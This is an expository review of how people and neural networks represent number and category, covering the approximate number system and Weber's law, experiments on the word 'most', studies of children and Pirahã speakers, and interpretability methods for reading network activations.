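# Non-symbolic representations of number and category in people and in learned models

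## What set-theoretic, symbolic and non-symbolic representations are

A representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else and helps to guide behaviour towards it. People can represent the number and kind of things in several ways. A gardener can write "8" on a label, see at a glance that one flower bed has more flowers than another, and recognise an aster without being able to define one. Comparing the beds at a glance requires no schooling, and Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues (2009), in *The Meaning of ‘Most’*, credit human infants, rats and pigeons with the same capacity to estimate number without counting. Psychologists call this capacity the approximate number system. Artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind current language and image models, also count and classify. They hold information as long lists of numbers, which resemble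 neither a written "8" nor a dictionary entry.

An internal state in a person or a learned model might represent a group as a set with definite members, or it might consist of discrete symbols that rules can rearrange. It might also represent a quantity as a level of activity, with no separate items. The difference matters for predicting mistakes or changing behaviour, but it is easy to miss because different fields use the same words for different things.

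### Sets, members and pairs

Picture a vase with five asters and three tulips. A set is a collection fixed entirely by what belongs to it, and the things that belong are its members. The asters make up a set A, the tulips a set T, and all the flowers in the vase a set F. Membership is all-or-nothing: a flower belongs to A or it doesn't, it cannot belong twice, and no aster belongs more than another. (People's everyday categories seem looser than this. Most would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, a judgement known as typicality.)

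A is included in F because every aster in the vase is also a flower there. Psychologists call this relation class inclusion when the sets are classes of things, and experimenters have tested whether children understand it. The cardinality of a set is the number of its members. Here, |A| = 5, |T| = 3 and |F| = 8. Numerosity is a related term for the number of items in a group as someone perceives or estimates it without numerals.

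It is possible to compare cardinalities without knowing any. Lay one tulip beside each aster until one kind runs out. If nothing were left over on either side, the two sets would be in one-to-one correspondence and so equal in number, whatever that number was. Philosophers call this equivalence Hume's Principle. In the vase the tulips run out and two asters remain, so there are more asters, and someone who cannot count to three could find that out. The general rule, as Pietroski and colleagues state it, is that one finite collection outnumbers another when some but not all of its members pair off with the whole of the other. (The word "finite" is needed. Some but not all of the whole numbers, namely the even ones, pair off with the even numbers, yet in set theory the whole numbers are no more numerous than the evens.)

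A set-theoretic representation, then, treats a group or category as a set with definite members, and compares sets by membership, inclusion or one-to-one pairing.

### Three senses of "non-symbolic"

In the psychology of number, "symbolic" means "with numerals". *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, a review of that field, describes the symbolic system as the ability to calculate exactly with signs such as Arabic numerals, and distinguishes it from a nonsymbolic system. In this sense, a child who compares two heaps of buttons by eye is doing a non-symbolic task, whatever format her mental representations have.

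Cognitive scientists and AI researchers use "symbolic" to describe the format of a representation. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe symbols as discrete units that combine in structured ways, and contrast them with the continuous vectors (lists of numbers) inside a network. *The best game in town* (2022) argues that much of thought has a language-like format and gives six properties of such a format. The first two are discrete constituents and the independence of fillers from roles. For example, "cats" fills the role of subject in "cats chase dogs" and the role of object in "dogs chase cats", but it is the same item in both.

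A symbolic representation is a discrete item of a definite type that rules can copy, combine and replace whatever its value. A non-symbolic representation carries a quantity or category in graded or distributed activity, without discrete items for rules to handle. A discrete code need not consist of sets and members, so "non-symbolic" does not mean "not made of sets".

Cheng and Kibbe (2025), in *What Kinds of Computations Can Young Children Perform Over Non-Symbolic Representations*, describe two systems that people have for quantity before they have numerals. For groups of up to about four objects, the parallel individuation system keeps one index for each object, a kind of pointer to its location, so a memory of three toys contains three pointers. Nothing in that memory stands for "three", but the pairing of pointers with toys represents the number implicitly and exactly. For larger groups,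 the approximate number system produces a single magnitude that increases and becomes noisier as the group grows, and that contains no information about individual objects.

Psychologists call both systems non-symbolic because neither uses numerals. Yet the pointers are discrete, and they are exact because they correspond one-to-one with objects, a relation from set theory. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* even gives each object "its own symbol, a kind of place holder" in short-term memory.

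| Representation | Uses numerals | Has discrete items | Works by members or pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" and "3" in a written sum | yes | yes | no |
| One pointer for each of three toys | no | yes | yes |
| A rough sense of "about twenty dots" | no | no | no |
| A graded quantity evoked by the digits "67" | yes | no | no |

Researchers dispute the last row. Adults comparing numerals such as 67 and 59 find close numbers harder to compare than distant ones, much as they do with dots, and Pietroski and colleagues take this as a sign that numerals connect to the approximate system. *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* argues against this because the effects for numerals and dots differ.

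A symbol must be reusable by rules as well as discrete. Cheng and Kibbe gave 99 four- to six-year-olds small problems with buttons, such as one button plus two more inside an opaque cup. They then asked which hidden total would make two unequal heaps the same. Children who had solved the small problems could use their answers to do this. In earlier work by the same pair, children could not do so with answers held as rough magnitudes. The pointers therefore have some of the combining power of symbols, though far less than algebra has.

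Numerals are mostly irrelevant when describing a network's activations. "Non-symbolic" without a qualifier will therefore refer here to a representation's format, meaning that it is graded or distributed and has no discrete items governed by rules.

### What a system computes, and how

Describing the judgement "more asters than tulips" in terms of sets leaves open how a person reaches it. Pietroski and colleagues borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, between the function that a system computes and the procedure by which it computes it, and they illustrate it with three imaginary speakers. Alex learned "most" as a comparison of numbers. Bob cannot count and has always understood it as pairing with something left over. Chris has only rough estimates. He is sure about nine dots against four but cannot tell eight from seven, and in close cases he defers to the others. The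 three always agree about whether most of the dots are yellow, but only Bob reaches his verdict by pairing.

Counting and pairing are both exact procedures, and Hume's Principle guarantees that they give the same result. Correct answers alone therefore cannot show which one a person uses.

A foundation for mathematics differs in the same way from a theory of how children learn it. Standard set theory defines zero as the empty set and every later number as the set of all smaller ones, so three is {0, 1, 2}. The logician Gottlob Frege essentially proved that all of arithmetic follows from Hume's Principle, given a suitable logic. These results concern what justifies arithmetic, and a child can share out biscuits without knowing them. They still influence how researchers expect people to think. Pietroski and colleagues report that most of the semanticists and logicians they asked expected people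 to understand "most" through pairing, so the question needed an experiment.

A forum essay, *We don't learn numbers from set cardinality*, shows how people mix up the two questions. It starts from a water molecule, H-O-H, in which anyone can see three atoms. A set cannot hold the same member twice, so the set of atoms would be {H, O}, with two members. The essay concludes that children probably learn number from multisets, collections in which a member may occur more than once. Applied to the vase, the essay's reasoning about sets would give {aster, tulip}, which also has two members.

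The best reply, from readers commenting on the essay, is that "H" names a type of atom. The atoms themselves are the first hydrogen, the second hydrogen and the oxygen, which form a set with three members. A defence in the same discussion is that people often do not care which object is which. Someone laying a table, for example, needs the right number of spoons and treats them as interchangeable. That is true, but the spoons are still separate objects in separate places. Using multisets to explain number is also circular, because a multiset is usually defined as a set plus a function that assigns each member a number of occurrences. Neither sets nor multisets become a theory of learning until somebody tests children.

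### The ratio effect

The approximate number system produces a recognisable pattern in people's errors. *1 < 2 and 2 < 3* describes one possible mechanism, an accumulator, which is a store that fills by nearly the same amount for every item. Its variability grows in proportion to the total.

The standard model makes this exact. A group of n items produces an internal value that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean n and standard deviation w × n. The constant w, the Weber fraction, measures how blurred a person's estimates are. To compare n₁ items with n₂ items, the person in effect subtracts one internal value from the other. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the true difference, and its standard deviation is w√(n₁² + n₂²), because the variances of independent quantities add. An error occurs whenever the difference comes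 out with the wrong sign. Hence

P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

where Φ(x) is the normal cumulative probability, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)* and *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* both use this model, writing it with the complementary error function in place of Φ.

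Take w = 0.14. For 10 items against 12, the quantity in brackets is 2 / (0.14 × 15.62), or about 0.91, and Φ(0.91) is about 82%. For 20 against 24, top and bottom both double, and the answer is again 82%. Hunter and Wellwood, in *Linguistic meanings interpreted*, rewrite the formula to show why. Divide top and bottom by n₂, and only the ratio r = n₁/n₂ is left:

|r − 1| / (w √(r² + 1))

Two quantities become harder to tell apart as their ratio nears one. This ratio effect is an instance of Weber's law, which also covers loudness, weight and brightness. Accuracy is 99% for five asters against three tulips but drops to 68% for 20 against 22, although the difference is still two. At a ratio of 7 to 8, which Pietroski and colleagues give as about the limit for adults, accuracy is 75%.

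The value 0.14 is only an example, and this constant varies much more than the way accuracy depends on ratio. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* gives an average of 0.11 to 0.15 for educated adults. But Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018) reviewed 68 studies in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* and found values for young adults from under 0.10 to over 0.60, depending partly on how the experimenters generated their dots. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* reports means of 0.24 for speakers of Awetý and 0.19 for speakers of Brazilian Portuguese, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy in that study depended strongly on ratio, and this dependence did not differ reliably between the groups.

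Exact pairing would not produce this pattern. Someone who paired off items and occasionally made a mistake would do worse on 20 against 24 than on 10 against 12, because there are twice as many pairs to get right. The standard model predicts 82% accuracy for both. The pairer would also do about equally well on 10 against 12 and 10 against 20, since each comparison involves ten pairs, but the standard model predicts above 99.9% for 10 against 20. The ratio effect does disappear for groups small enough for pointers. According to *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, accuracy is the same for 1 against 3, 1 against 2 and 2 against 3.

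### Reading a neural network

Researchers have to infer the format of people's representations from behaviour and brain recordings, but they can inspect every number inside an artificial network. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In a language model, a position corresponds to a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use a count that an earlier layer computed.

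A vector can hold several things at once by simple addition. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Several ways of reading networks rest on this idea:

- A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + b. Researchers record activations for many inputs whose quantity or label they know, then choose the weights that predict it best.
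- Sparse features come from a search without labels. A method such as a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. One such direction stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it the model fixated on the bridge.

A quantity that varies continuously may also trace out a curve or surface in the space of activations, which researchers call a feature manifold. To find out whether the network uses any of these representations, researchers have to intervene by replacing or removing part of the activations during a run and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. All these methods have limits, and the best known is that a probe can pick up information the network never uses.

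A vector can represent symbols even though its entries are graded numbers. Simply adding word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, so the representation must also encode who chases whom. McCoy and colleagues test an old proposal in which each filler vector (for "cats", say) is multiplied with a role vector (for the one chasing) by an operation called the tensor product, and the results are added. They trained a model with this structure to approximate the internal vectors of various networks, including seven large language models. Replacing the original vectors with these approximations left the networks' behaviour largely unchanged.

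Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks allows theories of the mind to drop symbols. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. McCoy and colleagues defend an intermediate position, limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. As evidence, they report that their edits to one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS, had the predicted effect about 90% of the time, which is well above chance but less reliable than true symbols would be. However, they chose the fillers and roles in advance and tested only discrete ones, so the result doesn't rule out graded quantities elsewhere in the same models.

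### Three tests

The pattern of errors is the oldest test. A graded magnitude produces near misses, and more of them as the ratio between the numbers being compared nears one, whereas a slip with written digits can turn 17 into 71. Errors can also distinguish procedures that use the same rough estimates. For a bunch of ten asters and eight tulips, Hunter and Wellwood's formulas predict that a person with w = 0.14 will be right 87% of the time if they estimate the two kinds and compare them directly. If they instead estimate the asters and the whole bunch, then subtract to get the tulips, the predicted figure is 73%, because the subtraction adds noise. However, if small numbers are more common in a learner's experience, errors may rise with number for that reason alone, and some researchers have reproduced such effects in simulated networks.

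Unlike a table of memorised cases, a rule transfers to unseen values. A rule that adds one to any number works on 57 even if 57 never came up in training. For a network, researchers can test whether their description of it transfers and whether its own behaviour does, and one can transfer without the other. McCoy and colleagues fitted their imitation model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still matched the network's vectors when "scientist" was the subject, so their description transferred. The network's own behaviour may transfer less well. In earlier work that they cite, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

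The most direct test is to intervene on the network's internal state. If a network stores a count as a symbol, replacing its state for "4" with its state for "9" should make it act as though it had counted nine, and this should work equally well for any two numbers. McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), however, reports that the success of number swaps in small networks depended on which numbers were involved, although the task used only whole numbers.

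Experimenters cannot swap states in a person's head. The closest they can come is to change the display so that one procedure becomes much easier, then see whether anyone uses that procedure. For instance, they can arrange the asters and tulips in visible pairs.

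## Children and adults judging quantity without counting

Researchers have run an experiment of this kind on the word "most". Quantity words are suitable because their meanings are easy to state in terms of sets. "Every flower is an aster" is true if the set of flowers is included in the set of asters, and "some flowers are asters" is true if the two sets overlap. Neither sentence requires a number. "Most of the flowers are asters" seems to require at least comparing sizes, because the asters have to outnumber the other flowers. *The Development of "Most" Comprehension and Its Potential Dependence on Counting Ability* (Halberda, Taing and Lidz, 2008) gives the example of 17 balls, nine of them red. An adult who wanted to be sure that most were red would count them, so one might expect children to understand "most" only after they have learned to count.

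### Children who know "most" but not "four"

Children take more than a year to learn what the counting words mean. A two-year-old may recite them in the right order while pointing at one toy after another, but treat this as a game, like reciting the alphabet. She then learns the meaning of "one", followed some months later by "two", and later by "three". Soon after that, she realises that the last word of a count gives the size of the group, and from then on she understands every number word she can recite. Researchers identify a child's stage by asking her for specific numbers of toys. A "two-knower" correctly hands over two plastic dinosaurs when asked for two, but grabs a random handful when asked for three or eight.

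Halberda and colleagues tested 100 children in Baltimore, aged two years five months to five years one month. All could count aloud to at least seven while pointing at toys, but only 43 had reached the final stage of learning what number words mean. The other 57 understood just the first one, two or three number words. Each child saw 14 pictures of crayons in two colours, mixed together on a screen, and a recorded voice asked, for example, whether most of the crayons were red or blue. The easiest pictures had nine crayons of one colour and one of the other, and the hardest had seven and six.

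The children chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they improved gradually with age. The ability to count made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for age, but age still predicted success when they allowed for counting.

Halberda and colleagues conservatively put the age at which children succeed at judging "most" at about three years and seven months. Fourteen children were older than this but could not yet count properly, and they averaged 64% correct, reliably above chance. Eight children were younger but could count, and their average of 57% was not reliably above chance. Halberda and colleagues conclude that knowledge of exact number is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding "most".

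The evidence for "not necessary" is the better of the two. Only seven points separate the averages, which is about the standard error of the difference, and eight children are too few for a score near chance to prove that they didn't know the word. (Some older children who could count failed the task as well, which helps the case.)

The children who could not count may have relied on rough estimates. None of them counted aloud, and the older ones fell to chance on seven crayons against six, as the ratio effect would predict. But they did worse than expected on easy pictures such as eleven against three. The older children who could count were right 79% of the time even on seven against six. They may have counted silently, or had sharper estimates, since these improve with age.

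It is also unclear how much of the meaning of "most" the children understood. When a picture has only two colours, "most" always agrees with "more". With 12 blue, 9 red and 8 yellow dots, there are more blue dots than dots of any other colour, but most of the dots are not blue, because blue makes up less than half of the total. Halberda and colleagues did not test pictures like that. They report an earlier study by Papafragou and Schwarz, in which someone lit some of the six candles on a cake and children said whether he had lit "most" of them. Three-year-olds agreed 60% of the time when he had lit only one. Two children in the crayon study understood "more" but chose the *smaller* group for "most" almost every time, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. So children of three and a half can usually pick the larger of two groups when they hear "most", well before they have the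 full adult meaning.

### Pairs that went unused

People who cannot count, or have no time to, may understand "most" by pairing items. Pietroski and colleagues tested this idea on twelve adults. On each of 360 trials, yellow and blue dots appeared on a screen for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to count them, and the participant answered "Are most of the dots yellow?" Each colour had between five and seventeen dots, in ratios from 1:2 to 9:10.

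The experimenters varied how easy it was to pair the dots. If people understood "most" as having dots left over after pairing, layouts with visible pairs should have helped them. The experimenters fitted the standard model of estimation to each layout and compared the Weber fractions, which measure how imprecise the estimates are.

| Layout | Arrangement of the dots | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
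| Scattered at random | no deliberate pairs | 0.32 |
| Scattered pairs | each dot of the smaller group close to one of the other colour | 0.33 |
| Mixed columns | a pair or a lone dot in each row, with the colours on either side | 0.30 |
| Sorted columns | all the yellow dots in one column, all the blue in the other | 0.04 |

Visible pairs made no difference in the scattered layout or in the mixed columns. Accuracy fell as the ratio neared one, along the same curve in all three of the harder layouts. Only the sorted columns helped. Participants were probably comparing lengths there, because the colour with more dots also made the longer column, and 0.04 is close to the 0.03 that other researchers have found for people comparing the lengths of two lines.

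Pietroski and colleagues also tested whether people can notice pairs in 200 milliseconds. They showed scattered pairs to 24 new participants and asked them for the colour of the dots without a partner. These participants did much better than those who had answered the question about "most", with a Weber fraction of 0.11 instead of 0.33. In the standard model, these fractions correspond to 88% and 65% correct when comparing twelve dots with ten. The participants asked about "most" therefore did not use an available method that would have improved their answers.

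People might still pair the dots but make mistakes when hurried. They could use one dot twice or miss a dot, and because these slips push the result in opposite directions, many would cancel. Meanwhile, at a fixed ratio, the true difference grows in proportion to the groups, from two for six dots against eight to four for twelve against sixteen. Pietroski and colleagues therefore argue that careless pairing would give better results for larger groups at the same ratio. Instead, accuracy dropped by about a third of a percentage point for each extra dot, a result on the border of statistical significance. They attribute the drop to crowding on the screen or to guessing. It counts against pairing with slips that cancel, but pairing in which a single slip could ruin the judgment might produce it.

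The control experiment has a weakness too. The people who looked for dots without partners also did worse as the ratio neared one. Pietroski and colleagues suspect that people estimate number automatically and find the estimates hard to ignore, even when the task does not call for them. They acknowledge that they cannot yet rule out another explanation, that people can pair dots in 200 milliseconds in every layout, including the random one.

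Their other argument does not depend on the layouts. Approximate number representations do not pick out individual dots, so people cannot use them to pair dots. Yet the participants clearly relied on them. If the participants understood the question as one about pairing, they would have had to infer the answer from estimates of two numbers. To do that, they would in effect have to know Hume's Principle and be able to represent cardinalities, which the pairing account was meant to make unnecessary. It is simpler to suppose that people understand "most" as a comparison of two numbers and estimate those numbers when they cannot count.

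With the sorted columns, people could easily see which colour had more, and they treated ten yellow dots and nine blue ones as "most" on 94% of trials. This is evidence against the possibility that many people take "most" to mean "clearly more than half", which would lower their accuracy at close ratios whatever method they used.

### From a quick judgement to the meaning of a word

How someone checks whether a sentence is true is different from what the sentence means. A person might find out whether most of the dots are yellow by asking a friend, but the friend's answer is not part of the meaning of "most". To learn about meaning from dot experiments, researchers need some principle that connects how people check a sentence to what it means.

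In *Interface Transparency and the Psychosemantics of most*, Lidz, Pietroski and colleagues propose the interface transparency thesis, which states that people judging a sentence prefer procedures that directly carry out the operations in its meaning. People may still use other procedures, for example when the sentence is about dots they can't see or when asking a friend is quicker. But if they follow this preference even when a more accurate procedure is available, their choice is evidence about the sentence's meaning.

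The thesis can distinguish between two descriptions of "most of the dots are blue" that are always true together:

- the number of blue dots is greater than the number of non-blue dots
- the number of blue dots is greater than the number of all dots minus the number of blue dots

The first description requires a person to pick out the non-blue dots. That is easy if they are all yellow, but research on visual search shows that people cannot quickly select things by the absence of a colour, or select several colours at once. If the non-blue dots come in several colours, a person would have to estimate each colour separately and add the results. The second description requires only estimates of the blue dots and the total, however many colours there are. Earlier work by Halberda, Sires and Feigenson suggests that adults can estimate about three groups from one flash, namely all the dots together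 and two of the colours. Adding up the colours should therefore fail when there are four or five of them, but subtraction should still work.

Lidz and colleagues showed twelve adults 400 displays for 150 milliseconds each. Each display had dots of two to five colours, and the question was always "Are most of the dots blue?" The number of colours had no effect. The Weber fraction was 0.29 with two colours, 0.32 with three, 0.28 with four and 0.32 with five.

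When there were only two colours, participants could have compared blue with yellow directly. Adults have Weber fractions of about 0.11 to 0.14 in ordinary comparisons of that kind, but the participants here did far worse. Lidz and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence for the thesis, because people seem to have used the subtraction that belongs to the meaning of "most" even though a better method was available.

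The loss of precision is about as large as subtraction would produce. Let b be the number of blue dots, n the number of non-blue dots and t the total. If a person uses the same estimate of the blue dots twice, once by itself and once in the subtraction, the quantity that decides the answer is twice that estimate minus the estimate of the total. If the two estimates are independent, its standard deviation is w√(4b² + t²), compared with w√(b² + n²) for a direct comparison. When b and n are nearly equal, t is about 2b and the first expression is twice the second. A Weber fraction of 0.14 would then look like 0.28. (With a fresh estimate of the blue dots for each use, it would look like 0.24.)

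Besides subtraction, the extra noise could come from turning a rough impression into a definite number, such as "sixteen". Adults also have Weber fractions of up to 0.35 when they do this, and Lidz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been doing it.

Kotek, Sudo and Hackl (2015), in *Experimental investigations of ambiguity*, object that the design may have led people to subtract. Participants answered the same question 400 times in a row. Estimating each colour separately would have worked only for the half of the displays that had two or three colours. Subtraction worked for every display, so participants might reasonably have settled on it regardless of what "most" means.

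In their own experiments, Kotek and colleagues let people take as long as they liked. In the larger one, 251 native speakers of English judged pictures with 20 or 21 dots in two or three colours. One picture had ten blue dots, six yellow and five red. Blue was the most common colour, but eleven dots were not blue, so "more than half of the dots are blue" was false. People accepted "*most* of the dots are blue" more often than "more than half" in pictures like this. About 40% of those who judged "most" seemed able to read it another way, with blue only having to outnumber each other colour separately. Kotek and colleagues sorted the people who judged "most" into groups by their answers to some of the pictures, and found the same difference between the groups in the other pictures. When they sorted the people who judged "more than half" in the same way, they found no such pattern.

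They conclude that "most" is built like other superlatives, from "many" and "-est", and that Lidz and colleagues saw only one of its readings. They would amend the transparency thesis to say that people prefer procedures that match the meaning *as far as the task allows*. That makes it harder to infer a meaning from an experiment, because doing so also requires a theory of the task.

This objection explains why the number of colours had no effect better than it explains the poor precision with two colours. Pietroski and colleagues never showed more than two colours, so their displays did not push people towards subtraction, yet the Weber fraction was still about 0.3. When people had unlimited time to look at ten blue and ten yellow dots, they almost always rejected "most of the dots are blue", whereas the standard model of estimation predicts an even split. But they had time to count, so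 we can infer little from this result about judgements at a glance. The two sides disagree about which reading of "most" is basic, but both describe it as a comparison of group sizes, and neither argues that people pair the dots.

### Exact quantity before number words

Adults don't pair dots in a fifth of a second, but pairing could still give young children their first idea of exact number. Rough estimates can't provide that idea, because they hardly distinguish twenty things from twenty-one.

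In *Toward Exact Number*, Izard, Streri and Spelke (2014) describe three principles a child has to know to understand that two groups are exactly equal in number. Rearranging one group leaves them equal (identity), adding or removing even one item makes them unequal (addition/subtraction), and replacing one item with another leaves them equal (substitution).

A child could have some of this knowledge without the rest. A child with only an approximate sense of number would judge that rearranging a group or replacing its members left the number unchanged, but might not notice that one item had gone from a large group. A child who thought of a group as one thinks of a family would notice any loss, but would also say the group had changed if one member was replaced, as a family would if a stranger took a daughter's place, even though the number stayed the same.

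Izard and colleagues tested children aged 32 to 36 months who had no words for exact numbers above four. The children had to keep track of five or six puppets, more than a small child can follow individually. The researchers therefore gave them one-to-one cues, which reveal a missing puppet the way a bare peg reveals a missing coat. The children then searched for the puppets by hand, so the test used no number words.

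With these cues, the children could work out whether there were exactly five or six puppets, as long as the puppets stayed the same individuals. When the experimenters added, removed or replaced a puppet, the children lost track of the exact quantity.

The swap is the most revealing of these. It leaves the number unchanged, so it should not trouble a child who is keeping track of number. It would trouble a child who is keeping track of whether *these* puppets are all back. Izard and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds use one-to-one correspondence to follow the identity of a set and do not yet use it to judge equality in number. Oddly enough, that makes the children's representation set-theoretic in one respect, since it has definite members and relies on pairing, while it still falls short of representing how many members there are. (The failures may have a duller cause as well. Every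 change gives a child one more event to remember, and a child can forget an event whose consequences she would otherwise understand.)

By the age of five, children have all three principles. Izard and colleagues describe a study by Lipton and Spelke in which an experimenter told five-year-olds that a box held, say, eighty-seven marbles. The children judged that the number word still applied after she shook the box, but not after she took out one marble. If she then put in a different marble, they went back to the original word. They did this even with number words higher than they could count, so they knew that such words name exact quantities before they could tell which ones.

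In Cheng and Kibbe's button problems, four- to six-year-olds used a small hidden sum to even out two heaps. Psychologists call this an unknown-addend problem because the child has to find a missing amount, like x in 5 + x = 8. Besides keeping track of three hidden buttons, the child has to treat "the three in the cup" as an amount that fills a gap elsewhere, which is close to what the addition/subtraction principle requires. The result cannot be extended to larger groups, because the totals were small enough for the children to keep a separate mental pointer to each button. Many children of that age can also count, so they may have silently used number words.

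### Matching rows of objects without number words

Adults whose language has no number words would make a cleaner test, and the Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, come close. Three teams have given them a matching task, which other researchers have since adapted for neural networks. The experimenter lays out a row of objects, and the participant lays out a row with the same number. In the simplest version, both rows stay in view, so the participant can succeed by placing one object opposite each of the experimenter's. In harder versions, the experimenter's row runs at right angles to the participant's, or a screen hides it before the participant begins.

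Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, reported that Pirahã adults did well with up to two or three objects but made more errors as the number grew. Their answers centred on the right number, with a spread proportional to it, as is typical of estimates. This happened even in a simple matching task, where they could have paired the objects one to one. If that is right, people without number words may not see that pairing two sets of objects guarantees they are equal in number.

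In *Number as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated Gordon's tasks, but their participants matched visible rows almost perfectly, including rows far too long for pointers. Participants only made errors like those in Gordon's study when they had to remember the number or transfer it to another arrangement. The team also argued that Pirahã has no word even for exactly "one". On their account, people can recognise exact equality without number words, and the words are a tool for keeping track of an exact number across time and space.

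Everett and Madora (2012), in *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language*, repeated the simple version of the task and found, like Gordon, that people could not consistently match more than three objects. They suggested that the 2008 study's participants came from a village where people had already received some training with newly invented number words.

All three studies found that Pirahã adults estimate once they have to remember a number above about three. The results differ on whether someone with no number words will spontaneously use pairing to get an exact match, and it is hard to say which is right because the groups were small and had such different histories. Even an exact match would not show that people were thinking about number, because they can make an equal row just by putting one balloon next to each spool of thread. The puppet study tried to separate pairing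 from thinking about number by changing the group after the pairing, and the children failed once the group had changed.

### Where whole numbers come from

Izard and colleagues describe several theories of how people acquire the concept of whole numbers. Some researchers believe children are born with an exact concept of one, which they can apply repeatedly to produce the rest, or with the knowledge that two sets are equal in number if their members pair up with none left over. Others believe children construct the concept of exact number with the help of symbols.

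The best-known theory of how children construct number concepts comes from the psychologist Susan Carey. In her account, children first learn the list "one, two, three, four…" as a string of meaningless words. They then attach the first few words to small groups that they can take in at once. Finally, they notice that going one word further along the list corresponds to adding one more object, and conclude that every word on the list names a number one greater than the word before.

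Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, argue that children's concept of exact number does not begin with approximate number. Whole numbers obey exact rules, for instance that each has one next number and that two groups that pair off one to one are equal in number, and they argue that approximate magnitudes carry no information about these rules. They also do not find that children learn their first number words by attaching them to magnitudes. In their view, children learn the small number words from small sets and the larger ones from the logic of counting. They do not dispute that people later link number words with estimates, as when an adult who sees a flash of 25 dots says "about twenty".

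Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From Numerical Concepts to Concepts of Number*, doubt that either early system leads to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on without end), even with a counting list. Suppose a child has correctly learned the first ten number words and has noticed that each stands for one more than the last. She cannot learn from this experience that the series goes on for ever. It might start again after the tenth word, as the hours do on a clock. She could rule this out only if she already knew that no number comes round twice, which is part of what the theory is meant to explain. Rips and his co-authors propose instead that children acquire general mathematical schemas and then apply them to objects. They look for evidence of true number concepts in a child's grasp of principles about *all* numbers, such as a + b = b + a.

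In a published reply, Halberda and Feigenson, in *Set representations required for the acquisition of the “natural number” concept*, agree that a great deal of learning lies between the early systems and natural number. They think, however, that both sides have left out an ingredient. Arithmetic concerns numbers, and children begin with collections of real things, so something has to connect the two. They argue that this must be the concept of a set, and that none of the usual candidates supplies it:

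- Tracking objects keeps Joe and Jenny apart as two individuals, and this alone never yields "the two of them" as a single thing.
- Approximate number leaves out the individuals. The magnitude for eight does not consist of eight magnitudes for one, and in some models the system never separates the items at all.
- Grammar contains operations for combining things, but an operation that joins any two items is not yet the concept of a group of two.

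To represent a set, a child must represent both its members and the whole they make up. Halberda and Feigenson suggest that children start by tracking individuals and then bind them into a set, and they cite their own work as evidence that 14-month-olds already do this while still remembering the individuals. A child would then have to generalise from one particular pair to any pair, and put the sets for one, two and three in order. Halberda and Feigenson know of no evidence that infants make this generalisation. The method would also work only for small groups, and for large numbers they accept something like the schemas of Rips and his co-authors.

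The experiments give each of these positions some support. The puppet study fits Halberda and Feigenson's description well, because the children there grasped the particular members and the group they formed, but could not yet treat the group as one of many with the same number. The five-year-olds who reasoned about eighty-seven marbles already understood exact number beyond their counting range, which is hard to explain if counting skill alone supplies the idea, though they had heard number words for years. The adult Pirahã support Carey and Barner's position, because their estimates did not turn into exact numbers after a lifetime of use. No result so far answers the argument about the series that starts again, since the experiments have only tested children with finite numbers of things.

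### Picking out two groups

The adults saw the dots for only 200 milliseconds, which was too short for counting. This does not rule out pairing, because people could find the dots without partners in the same time. The ratio-dependent errors show that the answers came from magnitudes whose noise grows with their size, but not that the magnitude was number, since Weber's law also applies to many other quantities. To control for area, Pietroski and colleagues gave both colours the same total area on half of the trials by making the dots of the more numerous group smaller, and people did just as well. Lidz and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy with the same control, so area may have had a small influence in their experiment.

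Both experiments also assumed that people can separate the items in one group from those in the other. People must do this before they can compare two cardinalities, approximately or exactly, because an impression of "about sixteen" helps only if it is an impression of about sixteen yellow dots. When a display is flashed briefly, people separate groups by visible features, and only within narrow limits. They can pick out the blue dots, or all of the dots, but not "the dots that aren't blue", although these also form a valid mathematical set.

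This selection is weaker than a set-theoretic representation. Attention to blue might only determine which parts of the image contribute to a magnitude. The viewer would then have no list of blue dots and could not say afterwards which dots had belonged to the group. The judgement still depends on relations between groups. If Lidz and colleagues are right that people subtract the blue dots from the total, the method works only because the total includes every blue dot. Someone using it would be relying on class inclusion, but with rough magnitudes instead of individual members.

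## Children and adults sorting things into categories

Someone who subtracts the blue dots from all the dots treats each blue dot as a member of two groups at once, the blue dots and the dots. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that young children cannot treat an object as a member of two categories at once in this way. In his best-known test, a child looks at a picture of five asters and three tulips, and the experimenter asks, "Are there more asters or more flowers?" Young children usually answer that there are more asters.

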